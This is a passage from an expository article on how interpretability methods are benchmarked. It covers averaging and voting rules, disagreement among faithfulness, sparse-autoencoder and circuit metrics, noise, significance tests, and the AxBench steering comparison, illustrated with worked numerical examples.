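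|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C (0.10, 0.50) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| D (0.85, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.864 | 0.50 |

A's raw lead on detection is 0.20 and B's raw lead on prediction is 0.15 throughout. Rescaling divides each lead by the range of scores on that metric, and the worst method sets one end of the range. C scores very low on detection, which widens the detection range and shrinks A's rescaled lead. D scores very low on prediction, which shrinks B's. Including C therefore puts B first overall, and including D puts A first, even though neither C nor D ever wins. Rescaling by the observed range thus makes the winner depend on irrelevant rivals, a problem that raw means avoid. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in the table has the same flaw.

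Dividing every score by a baseline's score can be just as arbitrary, because the winner can depend on which method is the baseline. With A as the baseline, A's mean ratio is 1 and B's is (0.70/0.90 + 0.55/0.40)/2 = 1.08, so B wins. With B as the baseline, A's mean ratio is 1.006 and B's is 1, so A wins. A geometric mean of the ratios puts B ahead with either baseline.

Designers can stop new methods from changing the order of existing ones by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at the score for guessing and the score for a perfect answer. These limits still determine how much a gain on one metric counts relative to a gain on another, but everyone can see this before the results arrive.

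### Task counts as hidden weights

A plain mean gives each column equal weight, so a topic with more columns has more influence. Suppose we add another prediction task to the example, and A and B again score 0.40 and 0.55. The means become 0.567 for A and 0.600 for B, so B overtakes A even though the new scores add no new information about either method. A wins when detection has more than 3/7 of the total weight, and the extra task lowered detection's share from a half to a third.

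One remedy is to average within each topic before averaging across topics. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, averages scores across the datasets for each task, so tasks with more datasets don't count more. It then ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks, which avoids mixing incompatible units but makes the result depend on which models are compared.

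The winner can also depend on how grouped criteria are combined. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared seven language models on performance, computational efficiency and social bias, with these groups of criteria weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A single weighted Borda count over all the criteria put DistilBERT first. Ranking the models within each group and then combining the three rankings put ALBERT first. DeBERTa had the best average performance but did not come first under either method.

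### The trade-off between diversity and stability

If a ranking changes with the weights, one might look for a set of tasks on which it doesn't. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, showed that this stability trades off against task diversity. They measured how much a benchmark's tasks disagree and how far its overall ranking moves after changes that should be irrelevant.

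Their measure of diversity starts by adding up each model's ranks over all the tasks. If the tasks agree, the best model has a very low total and the worst a very high one, and if they disagree, the totals bunch together. With n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

where S is the sum of squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. When three tasks rank three models identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18 and diversity is 0. In a Condorcet cycle every total is 6, S is 0 and diversity is 1.

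Zhang and Hardt measure sensitivity differently for different types of benchmark. For one that averages scores, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same proportion and keeps the models in the same order, so it affects the overall ranking only by reducing the task's weight. In the example with A and B, randomising more than a quarter of the detection answers would shrink A's lead there below 0.15, and B would win. Zhang and Hardt search for the mixture of noise levels that changes the overall ranking most, while keeping a minimum share of each task's answers intact, usually about 1 per cent or less.

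For a benchmark that uses mean win rate, they take the top fifth of the models and search for the set of weaker models that, when added, most changes the order of that top fifth. In both cases they record the share of pairs whose order reverses and the largest move by any model as a fraction of the longest possible move.

Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. Across eleven benchmarks based on win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. These may be lower because missing scores had to be filled in.

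| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

OpenLLM mixes common-sense reasoning, mathematics and science questions, while GLUE consists mainly of similar tests of language understanding. Even on GLUE, some choice of weights moves one of the 87 models by about 62 places in the ranking.

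These are worst cases, and no sensible designer would reduce a task to 1 per cent of its weight. But even when every OpenLLM task kept at least half of its answers, 13 per cent of model pairs could reverse and one model could move 45 per cent of the way along the list. Part of the trade-off between diversity and stability is unavoidable, since tasks that all rank the models the same way give the same ranking under any weights. A benchmark that repeats one task a hundred times is perfectly stable but has only the breadth of a single task. None of the eighteen benchmarks covers interpretability, but an interpretability benchmark that deliberately included conflicting qualities would be at the diverse end, where the choice of weights matters most.

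### What happens when leaderboards change their voting rule

Rofin and colleagues applied other ranking rules to the results already on existing leaderboards. GLUE's leaderboard, which averages scores, listed 30 systems at the time, with a human baseline in 15th place. The human baseline rose to second under plurality, which counts only first places, and under the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. It rose because humans were the best on several tasks, and under these rules a first place counts for more than a poor result elsewhere. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, three of the rules made the human baseline the outright winner. The claim that machines had overtaken people on these tests therefore depended partly on the decision to average.

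They also started with random pairs of GLUE systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the original pair changed. It never changed under the arithmetic mean. Under the Copeland rule, which ranks a system by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it, the order changed fewer than three times per run on average. It changed about eight times under the Borda count and about nine under Dowdall. Minimax, which ranks systems by their worst head-to-head defeat, was nearly as stable as Copeland, but partly because it produced 21 ties among the 30 systems.

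It is more useful to calculate which systems could win under at least one set of task weights. Rofin and colleagues searched for weights that would let a given system beat or tie with every rival head to head. On SuperGLUE, such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems. We can therefore rule out the other 12 without agreeing on how much each task matters, but 10 possible winners remain.

### Do good axioms settle the matter?

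One response is for designers to state the properties a fair rule must have and then use a rule that has them. This excludes some bad practices, such as rescaling by the observed range, but several rules usually remain, and they can produce different winners.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, carefully try to solve the problem of near-duplicate tasks in this way. They require that every task has some weight, that tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights, that very similar tasks have similar weights, that small changes to tasks change the weights only slightly, and that adding a near-copy of one task leaves the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged. Their solution represents tasks as points in space and draws a ball of radius r around each. Each location inside the balls counts equally and is split equally among the tasks within distance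 r. A task's weight is its share of the total. Adding a near-copy of one of two distant tasks changes the weights from 1/2 and 1/2 to roughly 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

They had to give up a stronger requirement, that a cluster of near-copies always have the same total weight as the task it replaces. Combined with symmetry, this requirement can force two nearly identical tasks to have very different weights. The requirements they kept are compatible, but a family of rules with different values of r satisfies them.

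The choice of r can decide the winner. Suppose the two prediction tasks from the earlier example are a distance d apart on a line, and the detection task is far away. If r equals d, detection gets 2/5 of the weight and B wins by 0.61 to 0.60. If r equals 3d, detection gets 6/13 and A wins by 0.63 to 0.62. Both rules satisfy all five requirements. The designer must also supply the distances between tasks, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to other research, and so has to judge how similar two tasks are instead of how much each should count.

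Desirable properties can also conflict. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to the top, assuming that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and doesn't affect other scores. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, the typical model needed 16 subjects under the arithmetic mean, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under mean win rate. Mean win rate is therefore the hardest of the three to rig, but it is also the one that depends on which rivals are in the list. HELM, a large family of language-model benchmarks, first used mean win rate because its metrics had different scales. In 2025 a new HELM leaderboard used mean scores instead, partly because mean win rate depends on the rivals.

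An axiom may also leave first place unconstrained. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) examines rankings based on users' votes between pairs of language models. The leaderboard LMArena fits a single quality score to each model, assuming that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse order. The fitted ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, so the top three are the models the minority likes least. The paper constructs another population with the same result for every pair, and therefore the same fitted ranking, in which every user's favourite is among the top three.

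They propose a condition called local stability. A top-k list fails it if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. The top three fail in the divided population because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all of them, which is above the limit of a third. In simulations based on LMArena data, the standard ranking failed the condition for the top four and top five when users within each group were very similar, while the new methods met it at every list length.

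A shortlist that serves different kinds of user would also be valuable in interpretability, where an auditor can often try several tools. But if the list has only one model, the limit is 100 per cent of users, so any model can come first.

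## Do different metrics agree on which method is better?

The choice of formula matters only because metrics disagree. Studies of feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuits have all found serious disagreement, partly because metrics measure different qualities and partly because some measure their intended quality badly.

### Why accurate metrics can conflict

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. The kinds that matter most here are:

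| Kind of metric | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation matches the model's behaviour; for example, deleting the words it marks as important lowers the model's confidence |
| Robustness | Small changes to the input barely change the explanation |
| Complexity | The explanation is short, or concentrates on a few inputs |
| Reconstruction | A sparse autoencoder's output is close to the original activation |
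| Sparsity | The autoencoder uses few dictionary entries at a time |
| Recovery of a known answer | The method finds a planted behaviour or a circuit chosen in advance |

These qualities can conflict even if researchers measure each one perfectly. A saliency map marks the pixels in an image that are behind a model's decision. A map that is identical for every image is perfectly robust, but it contains no information about the model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct every activation using one dictionary entry at a time and still give no insight.

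Faithfulness itself covers several quantities. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when someone deletes the marked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the marked words remain, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives "You are a liar and a cheat" a 0.9 probability of being abusive. With an insult but no "you" the probability is 0.6, and with no insult it is 0.1. Two explanations each mark a single word:

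| Marked word | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liar | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| you | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Deleting "liar" doesn't change the score, because "cheat" is still there. Comprehensiveness therefore favours "you", while sufficiency favours "liar". Neither metric is wrong, because comprehensiveness measures which word the score depends on and sufficiency measures which word is nearly enough to produce it.

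Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of the metrics comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity measures how badly attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input. The authors argue that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims, and that we have to determine this from how the explanation is used. For instance, American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the law's purposes help determine what a faithful list of reasons would be.

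### Twenty metrics for saliency maps

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured this disagreement with a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 17 saliency methods to models that classify images, 3D medical scans and point clouds, then scored the results with 11 faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity metrics. The benchmark covers 7,560 combinations and contains about 327,000 saliency maps.

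One of the methods, LRP Attention, traces a decision back through a transformer's attention layers. On images, three of the faithfulness metrics ranked it first, two ranked it 16th and one ranked it last. Its average rank was about 7.5, although no metric placed it seventh, eighth or ninth.

For each method, Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks did so in a large majority of cases for three methods, but in only about 27 per cent of cases for four others. When a method's ranks failed this test, anyone who picked one or two of those metrics could have reached almost any conclusion about the method. A failed test does not prove that the metrics rank a method at random, however, because each test used only 3 to 11 ranks.

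The metrics disagreed to a fairly similar extent across architectures and datasets. No single unusual dataset or model caused the disagreement, so averaging over more of them would not make the metrics agree.

Metrics can also agree with each other without measuring the right thing. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, doubt that they measure what people mean by a simple explanation. All three treat each pixel separately, so they give better scores to scattered pixels than to one compact region, which a person would find easier to read. Expected Gradients did best overall on faithfulness and robustness but came last on all three complexity metrics for images. Averaging faithfulness, robustness and complexity scores would therefore penalise it for doing badly on metrics that may not measure simplicity.

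### One metric, several winners

A metric can even disagree with itself when its settings change. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied a common faithfulness metric that removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks the model's confidence. A good explanation should make confidence fall quickly, which gives a low score. The user must choose how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with and whether to normalise the attributions. Changing only the replacement, from random noise to blurring, reversed the result on handwritten digits:

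| Method | Score with noise | Score with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Both replacements are common in published work. On chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods rank first by changing the settings. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency ranked first in every setting their search selected, though sometimes by very little.

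As a safeguard, they propose averaging each method's rank over all 18 combinations of settings. Saliency ranked first on three of the four datasets with the standard settings, but it had the worst average rank on all four. LRP had the best average rank on three datasets and Kernel SHAP on the other. An average rank is harder to manipulate than a result from a single setting, but they acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation and depends on which methods are compared.

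### What happens when the explanation is meaningless

Disagreement between metrics does not show which one is wrong. A more direct test is to score explanations known to be worthless. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used 14 metrics to score nine real saliency methods and three dummies that do not use the model. The dummies were random noise, an edge detector and the same blurred spot in the middle of every image.

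No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies badly across the models and datasets. Two of these metrics ranked random noise well on one of the networks. Another metric ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

The central spot got an excellent score on two robustness metrics. That score is correct, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable, but stability is not evidence of a good explanation. The edge detector ranked among the best methods on another robustness metric, although small changes to an image alter the edges it finds. Stassin and colleagues count this as a flaw in the metric. Random noise also did well on metrics that reward an explanation for changing when researchers scramble the model's weights, because noise changes every time regardless of the weights.

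More recent work on feature attribution has not solved these problems. *XAI-Units* (2025) describes the usual faithfulness and robustness metrics as only a rough guide to relative performance when the true attributions are unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still advises researchers to use diverse metrics and report where the metrics disagree.

### Sparse autoencoders: better reconstruction, worse concepts

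Developers of sparse autoencoders have usually tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors built SAEBench to check whether this also improves the qualities users care about. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics covering reconstruction, how easily a language model can describe entries, how well single entries detect known concepts, and how cleanly entries separate concepts.

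The metrics disagreed most clearly about the Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of generality at once. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than its leading rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics at commonly used sparsity levels. One of those five metrics measures absorption, a fault in which an entry for a general concept develops arbitrary gaps. For example, an entry for "starts with S" might miss a few S-words because more specific entries cover them instead. A developer who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the design that seemed best at separating concepts.

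The metrics also conflicted on dictionary size. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and made individual entries easier to describe, but made absorption clearly worse for every design except Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a single combined score would require arbitrary weights and could hide these trade-offs.

Some SAEBench metrics have since turned out to be unreliable. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man. They then delete the dictionary entries most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this metric on artificial activations built from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect autoencoder. With ten entries deleted, the metric ranked the perfect autoencoder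 below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted, its correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

A related metric, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation with true quality when the test deleted ten entries. Both metrics are among the five on which Matryoshka had led. This weakens the case for Matryoshka but does not refute it, because sparse probing, another of the five, tracked true quality fairly well, and the audit did not test the validity of the other two. Artificial features may also differ from those in a real language model.

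Chanin also compared the rankings that different metrics gave to autoencoders trained on a real model. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and only 0.08 for four close variants, partly because of noise. Developers usually need to compare close variants.

A modern version of the dummy test gave a more worrying result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built autoencoders in which either the directions of the dictionary entries or the pattern of their use was constrained to random values:

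| Metric | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.78 |

High scores on these metrics are not good evidence that trained autoencoders learn anything useful, although they may still do so. Averaging the metrics hides the difference as much as reporting them separately does.

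### How often does a faithfulness score prefer the worse circuit?

To test a circuit, researchers replace signals from the rest of the network and check how closely the output matches the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this score ranks the worse of two circuits above the better one. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, for which earlier researchers had published circuits, and ten tasks in partly artificial models with known circuits. They ran each of four automatic discovery methods 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 outputs.

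They then compared distinct circuits of the same size, from the same task and method. Their main faithfulness score used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, on 100 prompts. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the intact model's answer on 100 different prompts. For one task, comparing years, they counted correct answers instead. In both measurements, they replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts.

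| Discovery method | Misranked pairs, pretrained models | Average loss | Misranked pairs, partly artificial models | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

The loss is how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit did than the other circuit on the second set of prompts. Most of these losses are small. With 100 prompts, one point is one prompt, so many of the misranked pairs differed by only a few prompts. We also shouldn't expect the two measurements to agree perfectly, because a circuit can match the model's full set of probabilities more closely while giving the same top answer as the model less often.

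Other results are harder to dismiss. When Geng and colleagues set the signals from outside the circuit to zero in computing the faithfulness score, the share of misranked pairs in the pretrained models rose from 18.0 to 41.2 per cent. In a separate experiment, they made equal-sized edits to the known circuits. On the year-comparison task, switching to zeros raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, and the wrongly preferred circuits were worse by an average of 25.5 points.

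Geng and colleagues attribute the problem partly to what they call context distortion. Replacing signals outside the circuit also changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit may score well because it works well on the artificial inputs. They restored some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs and found a restoration that corrected the ranking in 96 of them, including on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that the replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking, but not that they cause 96 per cent of such errors.

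### Different virtues or a bad metric?

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disagreement about what to measure from error in measuring an agreed quantity. When metrics measure different qualities, the remedy is to report them separately so that users can choose a method that suits their purpose. A user who needs stable explanations can require a minimum level of robustness and then compare faithfulness among the methods that meet it. Averaging the two would allow perfect stability to offset a meaningless map's lack of faithfulness.

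When a metric measures its intended quality badly, researchers need to repair it or drop it. Averaging helps only with errors that differ from one metric to the next. Suppose A's true advantage over B is d, and metric k reports a difference of

x(k) = d + b + e(k)

where b is a bias that all the metrics share and e(k) is an independent error with an average of zero. Averaging many metrics makes the independent errors cancel, but the result settles at d + b, not d.

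For example, suppose A is better than B by 0.05, the shared bias favours B by 0.08, and the independent errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single metric then ranks A higher 38 per cent of the time, and averaging 20 such metrics lowers this to 9 per cent.

Geng and colleagues found shared errors of this kind when they scored each circuit with KL divergence and two other faithfulness measures, all calculated from the same runs. In the pretrained models, all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, or 8.5 per cent. If the errors were independent, all three measures would be wrong together in only 7 per cent of comparisons, even if each were wrong 41.2 per cent of the time, the rate for KL divergence with zeros.

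If every metric ranks the worse circuit higher, so will their mean and any voting rule that satisfies weak Pareto, which requires following a unanimous ranking. Arrow's conditions describe fair ways of combining rankings, but they don't correct an error that all the metrics share.

### Can formal rank aggregation help?

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) propose a more formal way to combine metrics. They start with three explanations of the same prediction, each of which ranks the input features by importance. They score each explanation for complexity, faithfulness and stability, turn its scores into a weight, and use the weights to merge the three rankings into one. They tried several formulas for setting the weights on five datasets and recommend one called TOPSIS.

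TOPSIS favors candidates that are close to an imaginary ideal, which has the best observed score on every metric, and far from an imaginary worst case, which has the worst. Both depend on which candidates are included. In the example from the discussion of averaging formulas, method A scored 0.90 on detection and 0.40 on prediction, and method B scored 0.70 and 0.55. With equal weights on the metrics, TOPSIS gives A 0.44 and B 0.56. Adding method C, which scored 0.10 and 0.50, changes these values to 0.80 for A and 0.76 for B. A now ranks above B, even though C scored lower than B on both metrics.

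Chatterjee and colleagues' test of success is also lenient. They mainly want the merged explanation to avoid the worst score on any metric, which a compromise between three explanations will often do. They judge it on the same three metrics they used to set the weights, so the test cannot detect a metric that rewards the wrong thing.

Kemeny's method has a better theoretical case. It chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, totalled across all the metrics. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) notes that this can be read as a maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking, meaning the one that would make the observed rankings most probable. Kemeny's ranking is hard to compute for long lists, but *What are the best systems?* (2022) explains that the simpler Borda count approximates it well under standard statistical models.

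That interpretation assumes that there is one true ranking and that each metric estimates it with independent errors. If three metrics each order a pair correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is correct 90 per cent of the time. But faithfulness, robustness and complexity do not share one true ranking, and the three circuit scores do not make independent errors. Rank aggregation is better suited to repeated measurements of one quality, using a metric that has already passed tests with both perfect and meaningless explanations.

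## Could a win come from noise, tuning or a weak baseline?

Even when a metric measures the right quality, a method's score in one setting is only an estimate. It depends on the test items and configuration the researchers chose, on randomness in training and, increasingly, on a language model that marks the answers. A method can also win because its developers tuned it more carefully than its rivals.

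### Sources of noise in one comparison

Test items are usually a sample from a much larger set. If a method succeeds on 70 per cent of all possible items, its score on a random sample of 100 will usually fall between 61 and 79 per cent.

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as a probe's initial weights or the order of its training examples. If researchers train each method only once, they can't tell whether a small lead comes from the method or the seed.

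Teams often tune a method's hyperparameters, which are settings such as how strongly to steer a model. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the winner's score. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of its method and reports the highest score. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the reported score will be about 0.03 too high on average. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of items and scoring it on another.

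A judge model also adds noise. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the output of steered models, with sampling settings that can give the same text different scores on different runs. Averaging many scores reduces this random variation, but not a systematic preference for one style of output.

### Why both methods should face the same items

Some items are hard for every method. If we test two methods on different items, one may win because its items were easier. If we test them on the same items, the difficulty largely cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

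Suppose methods A and B each try to identify the same 100 planted behaviours, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 55 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 25 |

A succeeds on 70 and B on 60, so A leads by 0.10. The standard error of that lead is the typical size of its random error. Had the methods faced two separate samples of 100, it would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.067

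and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero. With paired items, we can work directly with the 100 differences. Fifteen of them are +1, five are −1 and the rest are 0, so their variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/100) = 0.044, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19. The scores are the same, but the paired comparison gives reasonable evidence that A is better on items like these. Without pairing, each method would need about 237 items for the same precision.

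Pairing scores by item helps more when the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same items. It takes almost no extra work, but researchers lose the benefit when they copy a competing method's score from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves.

### Why more items can't replace more tasks

A narrow interval on one task says little about other tasks, because A's true lead may differ from task to task. With T tasks and m paired items in each, the variance of the average lead is

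(variance of the true lead between tasks)/T + (variance between items)/(T × m)

Adding items shrinks only the second term. With five tasks of 100 items each, an item variance of 0.19 as before, and a true lead that varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.049. Raising the number of items to 10,000 per task lowers it only to 0.045, while spreading the original 500 items over 50 tasks lowers it to 0.024.

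Pooling all 500 items and ignoring the tasks gives a standard error of about 0.019, less than half the correct value for five tasks. A benchmark can therefore report very precise averages that would change considerably with different tasks.

### When the explanation itself changes

In circuit discovery, noise affects the explanation as well as its score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. A discovery method averages each connection's effect over the prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages, so a small change in an average can add a connection to the circuit or remove one.

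In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. When the effect was estimated with a fast approximation called EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP and its variants on three simple language tasks and three small models, changing one thing at a time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

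| What changed | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of 100 connections share about 72 at the overlap of 0.561 found with resampling, and about 88 at the 0.790 found with new data. Resampling therefore changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because it is supposed to imitate collecting new data. One possible reason is that a resampled dataset omits about 37 per cent of the original prompts and repeats others, so the resampling figure may exaggerate the instability.

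Changing the discovery method's settings had larger effects. On a task about comparing years, two configurations of the same method, applied to a version of Llama 3.2, found circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. A benchmark that scored only this error would rate the configurations as practically equal, although they give different accounts of how the model works.

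Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A ranking can account for variation between resamples by rerunning each discovery method on many of them and comparing the distributions of scores, rather than one circuit from each method.

### Can a circuit come with a guarantee?

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) respond to this instability by keeping only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the data. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run an ordinary discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the method includes it in significantly more than a share t of the runs. If the runs are too divided to decide, the procedure leaves the component out.

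A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that no set of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset can reverse a certified decision, where

r = log(1.5 − t) / log(p), rounded down

The image-model experiments used t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covered one changed image out of 50. For GPT-2 small, it covered between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Reaching 59 required p = 0.99, which left each run of the discovery method with only one prompt on average.

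The certified circuits were also smaller, matching the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy on three language tasks with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. For each task, Anani and colleagues chose whichever of nine combinations of p and t gave the highest accuracy, a choice the ordinary method didn't involve. This probably mattered little, since the results for the three largest values of r were nearly identical.

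Repeating the whole procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 image classes gave a mean overlap of 0.973. This is not comparable with the 0.561 for resampled prompts, because the models and tasks were different and the underlying dataset stayed the same. The seeds changed only which examples the procedure deleted at random.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the discovery method's own settings, which caused the largest changes in the earlier study. A circuit can meet the guarantee and still be wrong, because a discovery method with a consistent bias will include the same wrong components every time. But Anani and colleagues show that much of the instability comes from borderline components that the circuit doesn't need, at least in image models and GPT-2 small. They have not tested larger language models.

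### Significance tests based on ranks

Researchers who compare several methods on many datasets often use Friedman's test, which Janez Demšar recommended for machine learning in 2006. It ranks the k methods on each of N datasets and averages each method's ranks. If the methods were equally good, every average rank would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test measures the departure from this with

12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

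where Rⱼ is the average rank of method j. A large value is evidence that the methods are not all equal. Each dataset counts once, however many items it contains, so the test doesn't treat extra items as extra tasks.

A second step looks for the pairs that differ. In the common Nemenyi version, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

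q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q comes from a table and grows with the number of methods. A critical-difference diagram places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that the test cannot separate with a thick bar. Readers can see at a glance which leads might be due to chance.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili objected in 2016 that whether two methods differ significantly can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Average rank has the same flaw when used as a voting rule, and here the flaw can create or destroy statistical significance. Suppose A beats B on 12 of 20 datasets. If only A and B are compared, their average ranks differ by 0.20, which is below the critical difference of 0.44, so A's lead is not significant. Now add three methods that rank between A and B on the 12 datasets where A wins, and behind both on the other eight. A is now four places ahead of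 B on 12 datasets and one place behind on eight, so their average ranks differ by 2.0. That exceeds the new critical difference of 1.36, so A is significantly better than B, although neither method's results have changed.

Adding methods can also make a significant difference stop being significant. If A beats B on 16 of 20 datasets, their average ranks differ by 0.60, which is significant when only those two are compared. If the three new methods come last on every dataset, the difference stays at 0.60 but the threshold rises to 1.36, so it is no longer significant. Some increase is reasonable, since more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm, but weak entrants shouldn't make a real difference between two other methods so much harder to detect.

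Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods using only that pair's results, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and then correcting for the number of pairs. The sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. That probability is 0.50 for 12 wins out of 20 and 0.012 for 16, regardless of which other methods are in the table.

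### The AxBench dispute

Significance tests can't correct an unfair contest. The best-known argument of this kind in interpretability concerns whether sparse autoencoders are any good for steering.

Wu and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models from Google. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions that language models had written for autoencoder entries. To steer towards a concept with the autoencoder, they added the matching entry's direction to the model's activations. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The judge gave each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The response's score was the harmonic mean of these marks.

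These are the average scores of five of the methods over both models and all four layers, out of a maximum of 2:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with instructions written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.543 |
| DiffMean, a steering vector from the difference of two means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

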